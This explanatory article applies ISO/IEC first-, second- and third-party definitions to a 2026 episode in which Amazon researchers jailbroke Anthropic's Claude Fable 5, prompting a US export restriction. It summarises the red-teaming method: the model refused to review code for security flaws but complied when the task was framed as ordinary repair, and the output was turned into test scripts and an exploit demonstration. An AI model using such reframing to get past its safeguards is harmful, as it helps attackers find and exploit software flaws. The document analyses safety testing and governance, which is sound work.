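# Does a jailbreak found by a company's internal security team count as an independent third-party assessment of a frontier AI model?

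## What first-party, second-party and third-party mean in safety testing

Companies that develop frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems available, rely on people who deliberately attack the models to test their safeguards. If a company's internal security team finds a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards, does the finding count as an independent third-party assessment?

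A jailbreak found by a company's internal security team usually does not count as an independent third-party assessment. If the team belongs to the developer, the developer has assessed itself. If it belongs to another company, the answer depends on that company's ties to the developer and the model. A company that buys, resells or partly owns the model its staff are testing will rarely qualify. Independence affects how much weight a government or developer should give to a finding that nobody else has checked yet, but not whether the jailbreak works, which another tester can check by repeating it. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes how the US Commerce Department restricted access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 after officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several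 other companies had jailbroken it.

### The ISO definitions

The terms come from conformity assessment, the practice of testing, inspecting and certifying things against requirements. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define them in the vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 17000, *Conformity assessment* (second edition, 2020).

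A first-party assessment comes from the provider of the thing being assessed, such as a kettle manufacturer that tests its own kettles. A second-party assessment comes from someone with what the standard calls a "user interest", such as a hotel chain that tests a few kettles before ordering a thousand. A third-party assessment comes from a body that is independent of the provider and has no user interest, such as a laboratory that neither makes kettles nor plans to buy any.

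The ISO/IEC notes under these definitions put the object's designers, owners and investors on the provider's side, along with those who advertise or promote it. A consultant from a different firm is still a first party if the provider controls them. The user's side includes purchasers, potential customers and organisations that represent them, including consumer groups, procurement agencies and regulators that enforce consumer-protection law. ISO's own documents differ on regulators, because *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) lists statutory and regulatory audits as third-party, alongside certification. A government body that tests AI models can therefore count as second-party or third-party, depending on the standard used.

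ISO/IEC warn readers not to confuse the three parties with the parties to a contract, so a laboratory can still be a third party if the kettle manufacturer pays it, as long as the manufacturer does not control its work.

ISO/IEC define independence narrowly, as freedom from the control or authority of another person or organisation. A minority shareholder or a large customer meets this definition because the company does not control them, yet both may care a good deal about the result of a safety test. ISO/IEC address this problem partly by defining impartiality separately, as objectivity about the outcome, and partly by excluding investors and users from the third-party category. For AI testing, it is more useful to define independence more broadly, as freedom from ownership, financial, operational and editorial ties that could shape what an assessor looks for or reports.

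### Where the inspection standard places an in-house team

A companion standard, ISO/IEC 17020, sets requirements for inspection bodies and classifies them by independence. According to ISO (2026), the third edition, published in March 2026, replaces types A, B and C with type A and type non-A. *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*, a notice from the British accreditation service UKAS, gives accredited bodies three years to switch, so both schemes will stay in use for a while.

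The older scheme is more informative about in-house teams. In the 2012 edition, which the Slovenian standards institute reprinted as SIST (2012), type A is the third-party inspection body. Type B is a separate, identifiable unit of an organisation that designs, makes, supplies, installs, uses or maintains the items inspected, and it inspects only for that organisation. Type C belongs to the same kind of organisation but need not be a separate unit, and it may also inspect for outsiders. Types B and C can provide first-party inspections, second-party inspections or both, but not third-party inspections. By analogy, a security team that tests the AI models its employer uses, and reports only to that employer, is a type B body.

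The 2026 edition defines type A more strictly. *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026), from the Australian accreditation body NATA, reproduces the new clauses. A type A body and its staff may not take part in the design, manufacture, supply, purchase, ownership or use of the item they inspect, "or similar competitive items". The body may not belong to a legal entity that does any of these things. It also may not be linked to such an entity by common ownership, shared board appointees, a shared chain of management or a contract, unless the link gives no influence over the result. Every other inspection body is type non-A and must keep inspection separate from its other work. In general, the person who designs or maintains an item may not also inspect it.

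The final draft of the new edition of ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment*, dated November 2025, holds type A and non-A inspection bodies to the same impartiality requirements, so being non-A does not make a body disreputable. The draft also allows one body to be type A for some inspections and non-A for others. For example, an inspection firm might be type A when it examines lifts and non-A when it examines the boilers that its parent company sells. It is useful to think about AI security teams in the same way, because a team's independence depends on what it is testing.

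Applied literally to AI models, though, the clause on competing items would exclude any team whose employer uses a frontier model, even a rival's. Probably few companies with the skill to jailbreak such a model use none at all. The rule suits boilers better than general-purpose software, but its list of ties is still useful for deciding which ones to ask about.

### Who the tester is and what the tester did

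People who write about AI testing often say "external" where ISO would say "third-party", but "external" is too broad. Suppose a developer hires a consultancy to test its model. Under ISO/IEC 17000, the consultancy is a first party if the developer controls the work and can be a third party if it does not. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) calls the consultancy second-party because it counts only organisations with no contract with the developer as third parties. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls it an "external" auditor but reserves "third-party" for regulators, journalists and others whom the developer has not hired. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) treats the consultancy's work as self-assessment unless robust safeguards against conflicts of interest are in place. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) equates the two terms, describing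 external audits as the work of independent third-party auditors, ranging from audit firms to civil society.

The literature disagrees mostly about hired contractors and much less about customers. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) defines a second-party audit as one by a contractual counterparty or someone the counterparty hires, and gives public procurement as its example. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) also counts customers and related organisations as second parties. A company that tests a model because it uses the model is therefore a second party under both papers' definitions and ISO's.

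*Pragmatic auditing* treats the auditor's relation to the developing team and the auditor's access to information as separate dimensions. This distinction can be extended to independence and formality, which also vary separately. Independence depends on who the tester is. Formality depends on how broad the test was, whether anyone fixed a protocol beforehand, what access the tester had, and what the tester reported and to whom. A developer's own staff can follow a written protocol with full access to the model and write up every result, but they still have no independence. A hobbyist with no ties to anyone involved can find a jailbreak in an evening through the public chat window and post a screenshot. The hobbyist is independent, but has shown only that one attack worked once.

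The common terms in safety testing fall in different places on these two questions, and some of them do not name assessments.

The statement that someone "found a jailbreak" can describe very different results. CNAS calls a jailbreak universal when the same added text draws prohibited answers across many different requests, even in unrelated domains, and non-universal when it works for only one or a few prompts. CNAS reports that by January 2026, testers had spent more than 1,700 hours and made about 198,000 attempts attacking Anthropic's defences, and had found non-universal jailbreaks but no universal one. Three months later, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours.

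Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests and also add classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests or outputs. A jailbreak therefore has to get past several systems instead of one.

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its failures, with or without a fixed protocol. In a report, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, calls structured attempts of this kind "adversarial testing" and cautions that the outcome depends heavily on the testers' skill and creativity. Finding a jailbreak proves that a model has a weakness, but even expert teams can miss a method of attack, so finding none is weaker evidence that the model is secure. In a bug bounty, outside researchers do the same work, and the developer pays them for reporting exploits.

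An evaluation measures a model's capabilities, or the strength of its safeguards, using tasks and scoring rules set beforehand. This is close to ISO/IEC's definition of testing, which is determining a characteristic of an object according to a procedure. Because the procedure is written down, another team can repeat it, and the Frontier Model Forum describes outside assessors who do this with identical prompts and scoring methods.

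An audit has the strictest requirements. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, it is an objective evaluation against requirements set in advance, and a company may audit itself. AI governance needs a narrower definition, in which an independent body with access to non-public information verifies a developer's claims and practices against stated criteria. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to the safety and security practices of leading AI companies, a broader subject than a single model. *A Framework for Assurance Audits* also requires formal access to the audited system. *Outsider Oversight* notes that work by journalists, academics and non-profits has exposed serious weaknesses in AI systems but does not conventionally count as auditing.

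| Term | Who the tester is | What the tester did |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Anyone; the finder's own ties settle the party | Open: it may come from one prompt or from months of work |
| Classifier | Not a test; usually the developer builds and runs it | Not a test; it is a safeguard that testers attack |
| Red-teaming | The developer's staff, contractors, customers, rivals or government institutes | Has a goal; protocol, access and reporting vary |
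| Bug bounty | Outsiders with a financial tie to the developer | The developer sets scope and reporting terms; researchers choose their methods |
| Evaluation | Any party with the tasks and suitable access | Fixed tasks and scoring, so others can repeat it |
| Audit | An independent body | Stated criteria, non-public information, a report on conformity |

Conformity assessment needs a requirement to assess against, which ISO/IEC define broadly as any stated need or expectation, however general. If a developer has announced that its model will not help to write malware, a jailbreak that produces malware shows that the model falls short of a stated expectation. If nobody has stated a relevant need or expectation, the jailbreak is still a finding about the model, but strictly speaking it is not a conformity assessment.

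### Two kinds of internal security team

The phrase "a company's internal security team" can mean the developer's own team or the in-house team of some other company.

Testing by a developer's own team is by definition a first-party assessment, because the organisation that provides the model is also assessing it. This holds even if the testers work in a different building and under a different manager from the training staff. *Pragmatic auditing* would count a separate team in the same organisation as a second party. The Frontier Model Forum goes further. Its report on third-party assessments describes open-ended testing by outsiders, then adds that such testing "can also involve internal assessors who are sufficiently independent" of the teams responsible for the original work. That separation is useful because people are poor judges of their own work, but the testers and the people whose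 work they test still answer to the same management, with the same interest in a release. The Forum's members are developers, and it states that it has not tried to match its categories to the established standards, so its usage is weak support for calling a developer's own team a third party.

Another company's in-house team is internal to its employer but external to the developer, so how its assessment is classified depends on the employer's ties to the model and the developer. If a bank's security staff attack a model before the bank deploys it, the bank has a user interest and the assessment is second-party. A company that promotes the model to its own customers begins to resemble the promoters whom ISO/IEC place on the provider's side. A shareholder is harder to classify, because the standard lists investors "in the object" without specifying whether that includes investors in the company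 that makes it. The two standards differ on rival developers. A rival may be independent of the provider and have no use for the product, which satisfies ISO/IEC 17000, but it makes a competing item, which disqualifies it as a type A inspection body. A security firm with none of these ties could be a third party in the full sense.

The terms first-party, second-party and third-party do not rank assessments by quality. A customer that will have to live with a model's failures has a strong motive to look for them and little reason to flatter the developer, so it may well search harder than a laboratory on a fixed fee. But the customer's interests also influence what it looks for. A bank's staff, for example, will try the attacks that threaten the bank, stop when the bank is satisfied, and report to its management, who decide what anyone else hears.

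Large technology companies often have several such ties to one developer at once. ISO/IEC give no rule for choosing between first-party and second-party in that case, but this makes little difference to whether an assessment is third-party, because a user interest alone rules that out.

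## Amazon's jailbreak report and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

Amazon's jailbreak report led the US government to restrict Claude Fable 5. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and sells access to Claude models through its cloud service. Most of the public information about the episode comes from Anthropic, from anonymous officials and company insiders, and from two outside experts who say they read Amazon's report.

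### Release and testing, June 9 to 11

On Tuesday, June 9, Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity, and released Fable 5 to the general public with much stronger safeguards. Anthropic had repeatedly said that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release because they can find unknown flaws in software and combine several into an attack. If Fable 5's safeguards failed completely, any user could use it to do this.

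Anthropic therefore made Fable 5's classifiers unusually strict. They block plainly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws). They also block ambiguous requests, such as searching code for vulnerabilities, which is routine work for both attackers and defenders. Anthropic also has the classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin", and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A jailbreak can therefore get Fable 5 to do something its classifiers should have stopped and still produce nothing dangerous.

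Amazon's researchers tested the model that same week. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), an account in Fortune, reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak. *Fix this code* (Kahn, 2026) reported on June 15 that it was still unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic and why it had decided to test the safeguards. Officials may have asked Amazon to test them. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico report in which an unnamed source said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. Amazon's spokesperson said only that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

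### How the finding reached the government

Fortune and Axios tell this part differently. Herrera and Nolan, citing two people familiar with Amazon, write that chief executive Andy Jassy brought up the jailbreak on Thursday, June 11, during a scheduled call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because AI-powered attacks threaten the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. He described the jailbreak but also stressed that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every developer's frontier models.

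Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* makes the approach look more deliberate. Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share a report on the jailbreak, and at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

Both accounts could be true, since Amazon may have followed up Jassy's remark by sending the report. But Fortune's version comes from people close to Amazon, which had a reason to play down its part in shutting down a product of a company it had invested in.

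The other five companies may matter more than how Amazon made its call, because if each had found its own jailbreak, officials would have had six findings to act on. CNAS says several companies besides Amazon jailbroke the model, whereas Axios reports only that they called. Anthropic's understanding on June 12 was that the government had received one potential jailbreak. Axios does not name the five companies or describe their evidence, so it is hard to tell whether they confirmed Amazon's finding, reported different ones or only passed on their concern.

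### The demand and the directive of June 12

An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early on Friday, June 12, trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic described a call at 1 p.m. Eastern Time that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without further details. Herrera and Nolan describe the demand as a choice between fixing the jailbreak and withdrawing the models. Anthropic's eventual fix was a newly trained classifier, which it announced 18 days later. It could hardly have trained and tested one in 90 minutes, so in practice it had little choice but to withdraw the models, at least while it worked on a fix.

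Going by the Anthropic source's times, the deadline passed at 2:30 p.m. with the models still online. Anthropic received a formal directive at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The directive was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, first reported in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Anthropic now needed government approval to offer Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States. Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties.

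Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, although the directive did not bar American citizens from using them. US export rules treat giving a controlled technology to a foreign national as an export even if that person is in the United States, and Anthropic had foreign employees and no reliable way to check its users' nationality. Simon Willison, a software developer, ran a script that queried Fable 5 about once a minute that evening and recorded losing access at 9:59 p.m. (Willison, 2026).

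This was the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Fortune that the letter relied on powers not designed for publicly accessible AI systems and that its legal basis was very shaky.

The government also gave Anthropic little evidence to respond to. Anthropic wrote that the letter contained no specifics about the security concern and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. The company responded to a report that it had reviewed and believed was the basis for the directive, but it did not publicly confirm that the report was Amazon's until June 30.

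### What Amazon's researchers found

Katie Moussouris gives the fullest public description of the experiment in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. She runs the security company Luta Security, and Anthropic had privately sent her the report for her opinion. She calls the report a "third-party research paper", apparently in the everyday sense of work by someone other than the developer.

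According to Moussouris, the researchers assembled open-source code with publicly listed vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted flaws. They gave this code to Fable 5, Mythos and a model from Anthropic's older Opus line. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but cooperated when the researchers presented the task as ordinary repair work. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing the repairs. Kahn explains that an attacker might want the same output because a model has to locate a flaw before it can repair it, so the repair shows where the flaw is.

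Anthropic's descriptions are shorter and changed slightly over time. On June 12 it described a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities. On June 30 it added that in one case the model had produced code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Moussouris does not mention an exploit, only test scripts that the researchers made from the model's output. The exploit code and the test scripts may be the same thing, because a script that checks whether a repair works often has to trigger the original flaw. Who did the work matters because an unskilled attacker could benefit if Fable 5 wrote working exploit code with little help, but would gain much less if skilled researchers had to assemble it from the model's repairs.

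The researchers already knew where the flaws in the test material were, which made it easy to check Fable 5's answers. This is a reasonable way to find out whether the model will do work that its safeguards are supposed to block. But it provides little evidence about whether the jailbreak would help someone find unknown flaws or link several into an attack, the abilities that had made Mythos alarming. Kahn notes that the jailbreak, as Moussouris describes it, did not unlock Mythos's most powerful abilities.

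### Who checked the finding

Anthropic made the first known check. By the evening of June 12 it had concluded that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities without any jailbreak. It published a fuller comparison on June 30. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, were among the less capable models that could identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. For the single exploit, Anthropic reported that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It listed eight:

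- Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8
- OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5
- Kimi K2.7

If these results are right, the jailbreak's capability gain (what it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow) was close to zero for the tasks in the report. But the results come from Anthropic, whose product was offline, and its announcement does not include the prompts, the number of attempts or the amount of guidance each model received. Guidance matters because a model can find a flaw more easily after someone points it to the right file.

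The comparison has another weakness, which would remain even if an outsider had run it. Easy tasks cannot separate strong models from weak ones. If the flaws in Amazon's test material were as simple as Anthropic says, Haiku 4.5 and Fable 5 would both succeed, and their equal scores would not show what the same jailbreak could get Fable 5 to do on harder code. Finding out would require running the technique on difficult, previously unknown vulnerabilities and comparing Fable 5 with the other models. Neither Anthropic nor Moussouris describes such a test.

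Moussouris based her assessment on reading the report and does not mention repeating the experiment. By June 15 she had concluded that the researchers had not bypassed a safeguard, because repairing code and testing the repair is what defenders need a model to do. She also predicted that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that trying would make the model worse for defence.

Moussouris is well qualified to judge. She co-wrote the international standards for disclosing and handling software vulnerabilities and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department, which issued the directive. She told The Atlantic, in a passage Willison reproduces, that Anthropic was not paying her. But Anthropic chose her, which seems to have hurt her credibility with the administration. Kahn relays an Axios report in which an unnamed source said officials regarded her as a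 "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's decision to consult her may have helped bring on the controls. Her politics have no bearing on what the code does, but the government had no part in choosing her and was not inclined to accept her verdict.

A second expert, former Facebook chief security officer Alex Stamos, said he had reviewed the research and agreed with Anthropic's assessment, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours*. Moussouris had written earlier that she appeared to be the only outside expert to have read the paper, so Stamos probably saw it after she did, or without her knowledge.

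Stamos also organised an open letter against the controls, which about 100 security professionals had signed by June 15. The signatories argued that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws, but not uniquely so, and that GPT-5.5, Kimi and Anthropic's own Opus and Sonnet models could do similar code reviews. Moussouris acknowledges that her colleagues had not read Amazon's paper when they signed, so the letter is not a check on Amazon's work, though it is useful evidence about what other models could do in June 2026.

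The role of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, is much harder to establish. Three press reports concern it:

- Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, write that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. The background was a quarrel over who had access to Mythos. Anthropic had given officials a list of 111 additional organisations and later disclosed about 50 more, one of them a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Gizmodo points out that the Post belongs to Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, as the newspaper's own story disclosed.
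- TechSpot, citing The Economist, reports that Senator Mark Warner quoted the NSA's director as saying that Mythos had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours during an authorised exercise. No government agency has confirmed this, according to TechSpot.
- AInauten's *The White House Wants Anthropic to Block All Jailbreaks*, a brief summary of a Wired article, attributes to Wired the claim that the NSA found ways to disable some of the safeguards. It gives no date for this.

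The first two reports help explain why officials were already anxious about Mythos. Only the third concerns a test of the safeguards, and it does not say that the test came before the directive. None of them describes the NSA checking Amazon's finding before June 12. Such a check would matter a great deal, because the government would then have acted on a finding that its own specialists had confirmed.

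### The dispute over severity

The government's public case came mainly from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House on AI. According to Nolan, Sacks wrote on X that a highly credible, trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that it had reluctantly imposed the controls after he refused. Albergotti (2026), in the Semafor article *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, quotes Sacks's charge that Anthropic had put the continued sale of a consumer product ahead of safety. Another source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said the company could have avoided the affair by moving to fix or pause access.

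Sacks's account is partly second-hand. In a passage that Tom's Hardware reproduces, he introduced it as what he believed to be true after conversations with people inside and outside government. His description of Amazon also supports the company's credibility more than the seriousness of the jailbreak. A partner's credibility is a good reason to look at its report quickly, but it does not show how much the jailbreak would help an attacker.

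Officials also had a technical argument. One told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because they had not reached Mythos's level. On this view, the threat comes from the underlying model. Fable 5 is Mythos with safeguards added, so any hole in them is a warning that someone may soon find a bigger one. An outside company had found this hole within about two days of the release.

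Anthropic judged the jailbreak by its output, which was help with routine defensive work that weaker models could also give. It called the jailbreak narrow and non-universal, and said it exposed no capability unique to Mythos. It added that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, despite thousands of hours of attempts by government bodies, private organisations and its own staff before the launch. Anthropic argued that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any developer, so a rule requiring a model's recall over a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

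Both arguments depend on how strongly a narrow jailbreak predicts a serious one. Anthropic deliberately made its classifiers block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and expected users to get some of these through. This weakens the government's argument, because getting such a request through reveals little about the defences around more dangerous ones. But Anthropic's own scheme classes a search for vulnerabilities as ambiguous, a step closer to harmful than requests in the safety margin, and the model also produced an exploit. On the public evidence, Anthropic's claim about the immediate danger is better supported than the government's argument. The government's worry about what might come next was reasonable, but Amazon's report was weak evidence for it.

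Whether Anthropic was slow to act is a separate question. If Amazon notified Anthropic promptly, as Fortune reported, Anthropic probably knew about the jailbreak before Friday's calls. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the government had given no earlier sign that it saw a national security threat. Anthropic may have treated the finding as minor. It later wrote that it "moved quickly" to address the bypass, but the work it describes with the government and Amazon took place in the weeks after the directive.

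Some observers suspected that the jailbreak was not the real reason, or not the only one. Albergotti, citing one person familiar with the matter, reported that the administration also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Nolan, summarizing the Semafor report, wrote that the group had used Amazon's jailbreak, but that claim does not appear in Albergotti's article as updated on June 13. An Anthropic spokesperson told Semafor that the White House never raised Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak and the controls. In a statement to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop, Warner, a Democrat, pointed to the administration's open hostility towards Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. Sacks denied that this dispute had played any part.

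### The new classifier and the end of the controls

By Sunday, June 14, senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington to meet officials. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had ended without agreement by Tuesday, and that officials were said to be insisting on safeguards nobody could bypass. Security experts consider such safeguards impossible with current methods. By Thursday, June 18, Politico was reporting that the two sides were working on a deal that would include a joint framework for judging how dangerous future jailbreaks are.

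On June 26 the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5, the less protected of the two models, to a set of US organisations that the government had approved. On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them, and on July 1 Anthropic made Fable 5 available again worldwide.

In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* puts the figure at 99.9%, but Anthropic's announcement supports only the lower one. The difference is large for an attacker who can keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would have a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. At 0.1% per attempt, the chance would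 be about 10%. Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic monitors for repeated abuse. It also says that whatever gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker.

The figure covers only one technique, and it may overstate how much the fix limited attackers. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same exploit. If Anthropic's comparison is right, a blocked user may get much the same help from the weaker model. That would fit the company's claim that the jailbreak was never very dangerous, but it would also mean the new classifier did little to reduce the risk.

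Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris's prediction was therefore half right. Anthropic did find a way to block the technique, by its own measurements, but the fix makes defenders' work somewhat harder. In a later post, Moussouris criticised "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders from finding bugs while adversaries carry on.

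The last check came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests frontier models. Anthropic wrote on June 30 that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, government testers thought highly of the old safeguards, even though a weakness in them had led the testers' own department to restrict the model. Part of this judgement may predate the directive, because Anthropic had worked with the US government on testing before the launch and does not say when CAISI tested the old safeguards. Anthropic also does not say whether CAISI tried Amazon's technique or measured the 99% figure itself.

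Lutnick confirmed the outcome on X, writing that his department had worked with Anthropic for two weeks "to analyze and approve Fable 5", but he did not say what standard the model had met. It cannot have been the one that officials reportedly demanded in mid-June, since Anthropic still maintained on June 30 that no model could be fully jailbreak-proof. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the decision but wrote on LinkedIn that the affair showed the risks of making policy ad hoc.

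### What remains unpublished

Amazon does not appear to have published its report. Outsiders know its contents only from Anthropic, which had a product to defend, and from people who received the report privately. Without it, no independent team can repeat the experiment as Amazon ran it. Keeping the report private made sense while the technique still worked, but the case for doing so is weaker now that Anthropic says it blocks the technique and the press has described the general method.

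As far as the public record shows, the government has not released any technical analysis it made before the directive. CAISI's results are public only in Anthropic's one-sentence summary, and Anthropic's announcement gives the outcome of its model comparison but not the method. There is also no public account of what the other five companies told officials.

It is also unclear when Amazon first warned Anthropic, and whether it tested Fable 5 on its own initiative or at the government's request. Why Amazon ran the tests affects how to classify them, since a company that tests a model at a regulator's request is acting at least partly on the regulator's behalf.

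## Whether Amazon's finding was a third-party assessment

Amazon's finding was not a third-party assessment, because Amazon uses Anthropic's models and ISO/IEC's definition excludes anyone with a user's interest in what is being assessed. Amazon also owns a large stake in Anthropic, rents it computing power, sells its models and competes with it. The finding is best described as second-party, a report of one weakness by an organisation with a user's interest. Whatever Amazon's interests, Anthropic has accepted that the jailbreak worked.

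### Amazon's ties to Anthropic

Amazon agreed in 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Amazon announced another $4 billion in November 2024, and Anthropic announced a further $5 billion from Amazon in April 2026, with up to $20 billion to follow. The first three sums add up to the "at least $13 billion" that Herrera and Nolan reported during the suspension. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, an article on the prospectus for Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), later gave a total of about $18 billion. The total is higher because Amazon bought $10 billion of stock in the second quarter of 2026, twice the $5 billion announced in April, according to Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock*.

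By then the stake was worth far more than Amazon had paid for it. Five days before Fable 5 came out, Fortune (2026) put it at roughly $74 billion on paper, based on a company filing from April. That figure reflected a $380 billion valuation of Anthropic, which investors had since valued at $965 billion. For the second quarter, which included the suspension, Amazon reported $53.4 billion in pre-tax non-operating income, mostly from its Anthropic investments. Its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), made an operating profit of $16.6 billion in the same quarter.

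But Amazon does not control Anthropic. After the 2024 investment, it had a minority stake and no board seat, according to the newsletter article *AI Power Couple Recommits*. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* reports that Amazon would hold 14.7% of Anthropic's stock after the IPO, all in non-voting shares.

The two companies also depend on each other commercially. AWS is Anthropic's main cloud provider and, since 2024, its main partner for training models. In April 2026 Amazon agreed to supply up to five gigawatts of capacity on its Trainium chips. According to the Hindustan Times article, Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon through 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity.

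In the other direction, AWS sells Claude through Bedrock, its service for renting AI models, and more than 100,000 customers run Claude on AWS. Reuters calculates in *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) that 47% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came through Amazon and Google, which kept about 16 cents of every dollar.

Amazon is also a user. It was one of the 12 launch partners in Project Glasswing, which let it use Mythos to find and fix flaws in its own software. Few of its staff seem to have used Fable 5, which was online for less than four days, and an Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that some colleagues regretted never getting to use it. That hardly weakens Amazon's user interest, because ISO/IEC count potential customers as users too.

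Finally, Amazon competes with Anthropic. It develops its own AI models, and OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, has committed to use about two gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium capacity from 2027. According to a reposted GeekWire article, Amazon also invested $50 billion in OpenAI in February 2026. If that is right, Amazon had committed more money to OpenAI than to Anthropic.

### What Amazon stood to gain or lose

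Each of these ties gave Amazon a different reason to report a jailbreak or keep quiet about it. The table lists the likely incentives, inferred from Amazon's business. Nobody has shown that any of them influenced its researchers or its chief executive, Andy Jassy.

| Amazon's position | If the government forces Fable 5 offline | Likely effect on reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Investor | The stake may lose value and the IPO becomes harder | Favours a private warning to Anthropic over a call to officials |
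| Cloud supplier | Little changes, because Anthropic owes its minimum spending anyway | Weak |
| Distributor | Amazon loses fees, but no longer offers customers a model that attackers might misuse | Mixed |
| User and Glasswing partner | Amazon may lose a tool for repairing its own software | Favours testing, but not a ban |
| Rival developer and supplier to OpenAI | Some customers may move to competing models | Favours telling officials |
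| Supplier to government | Officials may appreciate the warning | Favours telling officials |

Amazon's investment in Anthropic was probably its largest financial interest, and the report to officials went against it. Semafor's *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* pointed out that a company can hardly go public at nearly $1 trillion while one of its key products is off the market. Anthropic later listed the June restrictions in its prospectus among the government actions that could harm its business, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

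People tend to believe a statement that harms the speaker's interests. This is a reasonable argument in Amazon's favour, but only if Amazon expected the harm. Herrera and Nolan write that it is unclear whether Jassy expected export controls, although he almost certainly knew about the tension between Anthropic and the administration. If he expected Anthropic to fix the problem within days, calling officials would have seemed to carry little risk. Amazon could also absorb a loss. Asianet Newsable puts the 14.7% stake at about 5% of Amazon's market value in November 2026, and an 18-day suspension would probably have threatened only a small part of the stake's value.

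The distributor's interest is easier to overlook. A cloud company that knows about an unfixed jailbreak and keeps selling the model can expect to be blamed if an attacker uses it. Telling the government protects the company from that blame, even if the jailbreak proves trivial. A cautious distributor therefore has a reason to report minor findings as well as serious ones and leave others to sort them out. Officials could then overestimate the danger even if the distributor has not invented or exaggerated anything.

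Axios asked why Amazon would do such damage to a company in which it was a major investor. Amazon's only answer has been that governments often consult it on security risks. Its motives remain unknown and it had competing interests, which is a reason to check the report rather than dismiss it.

### The arguments about classification

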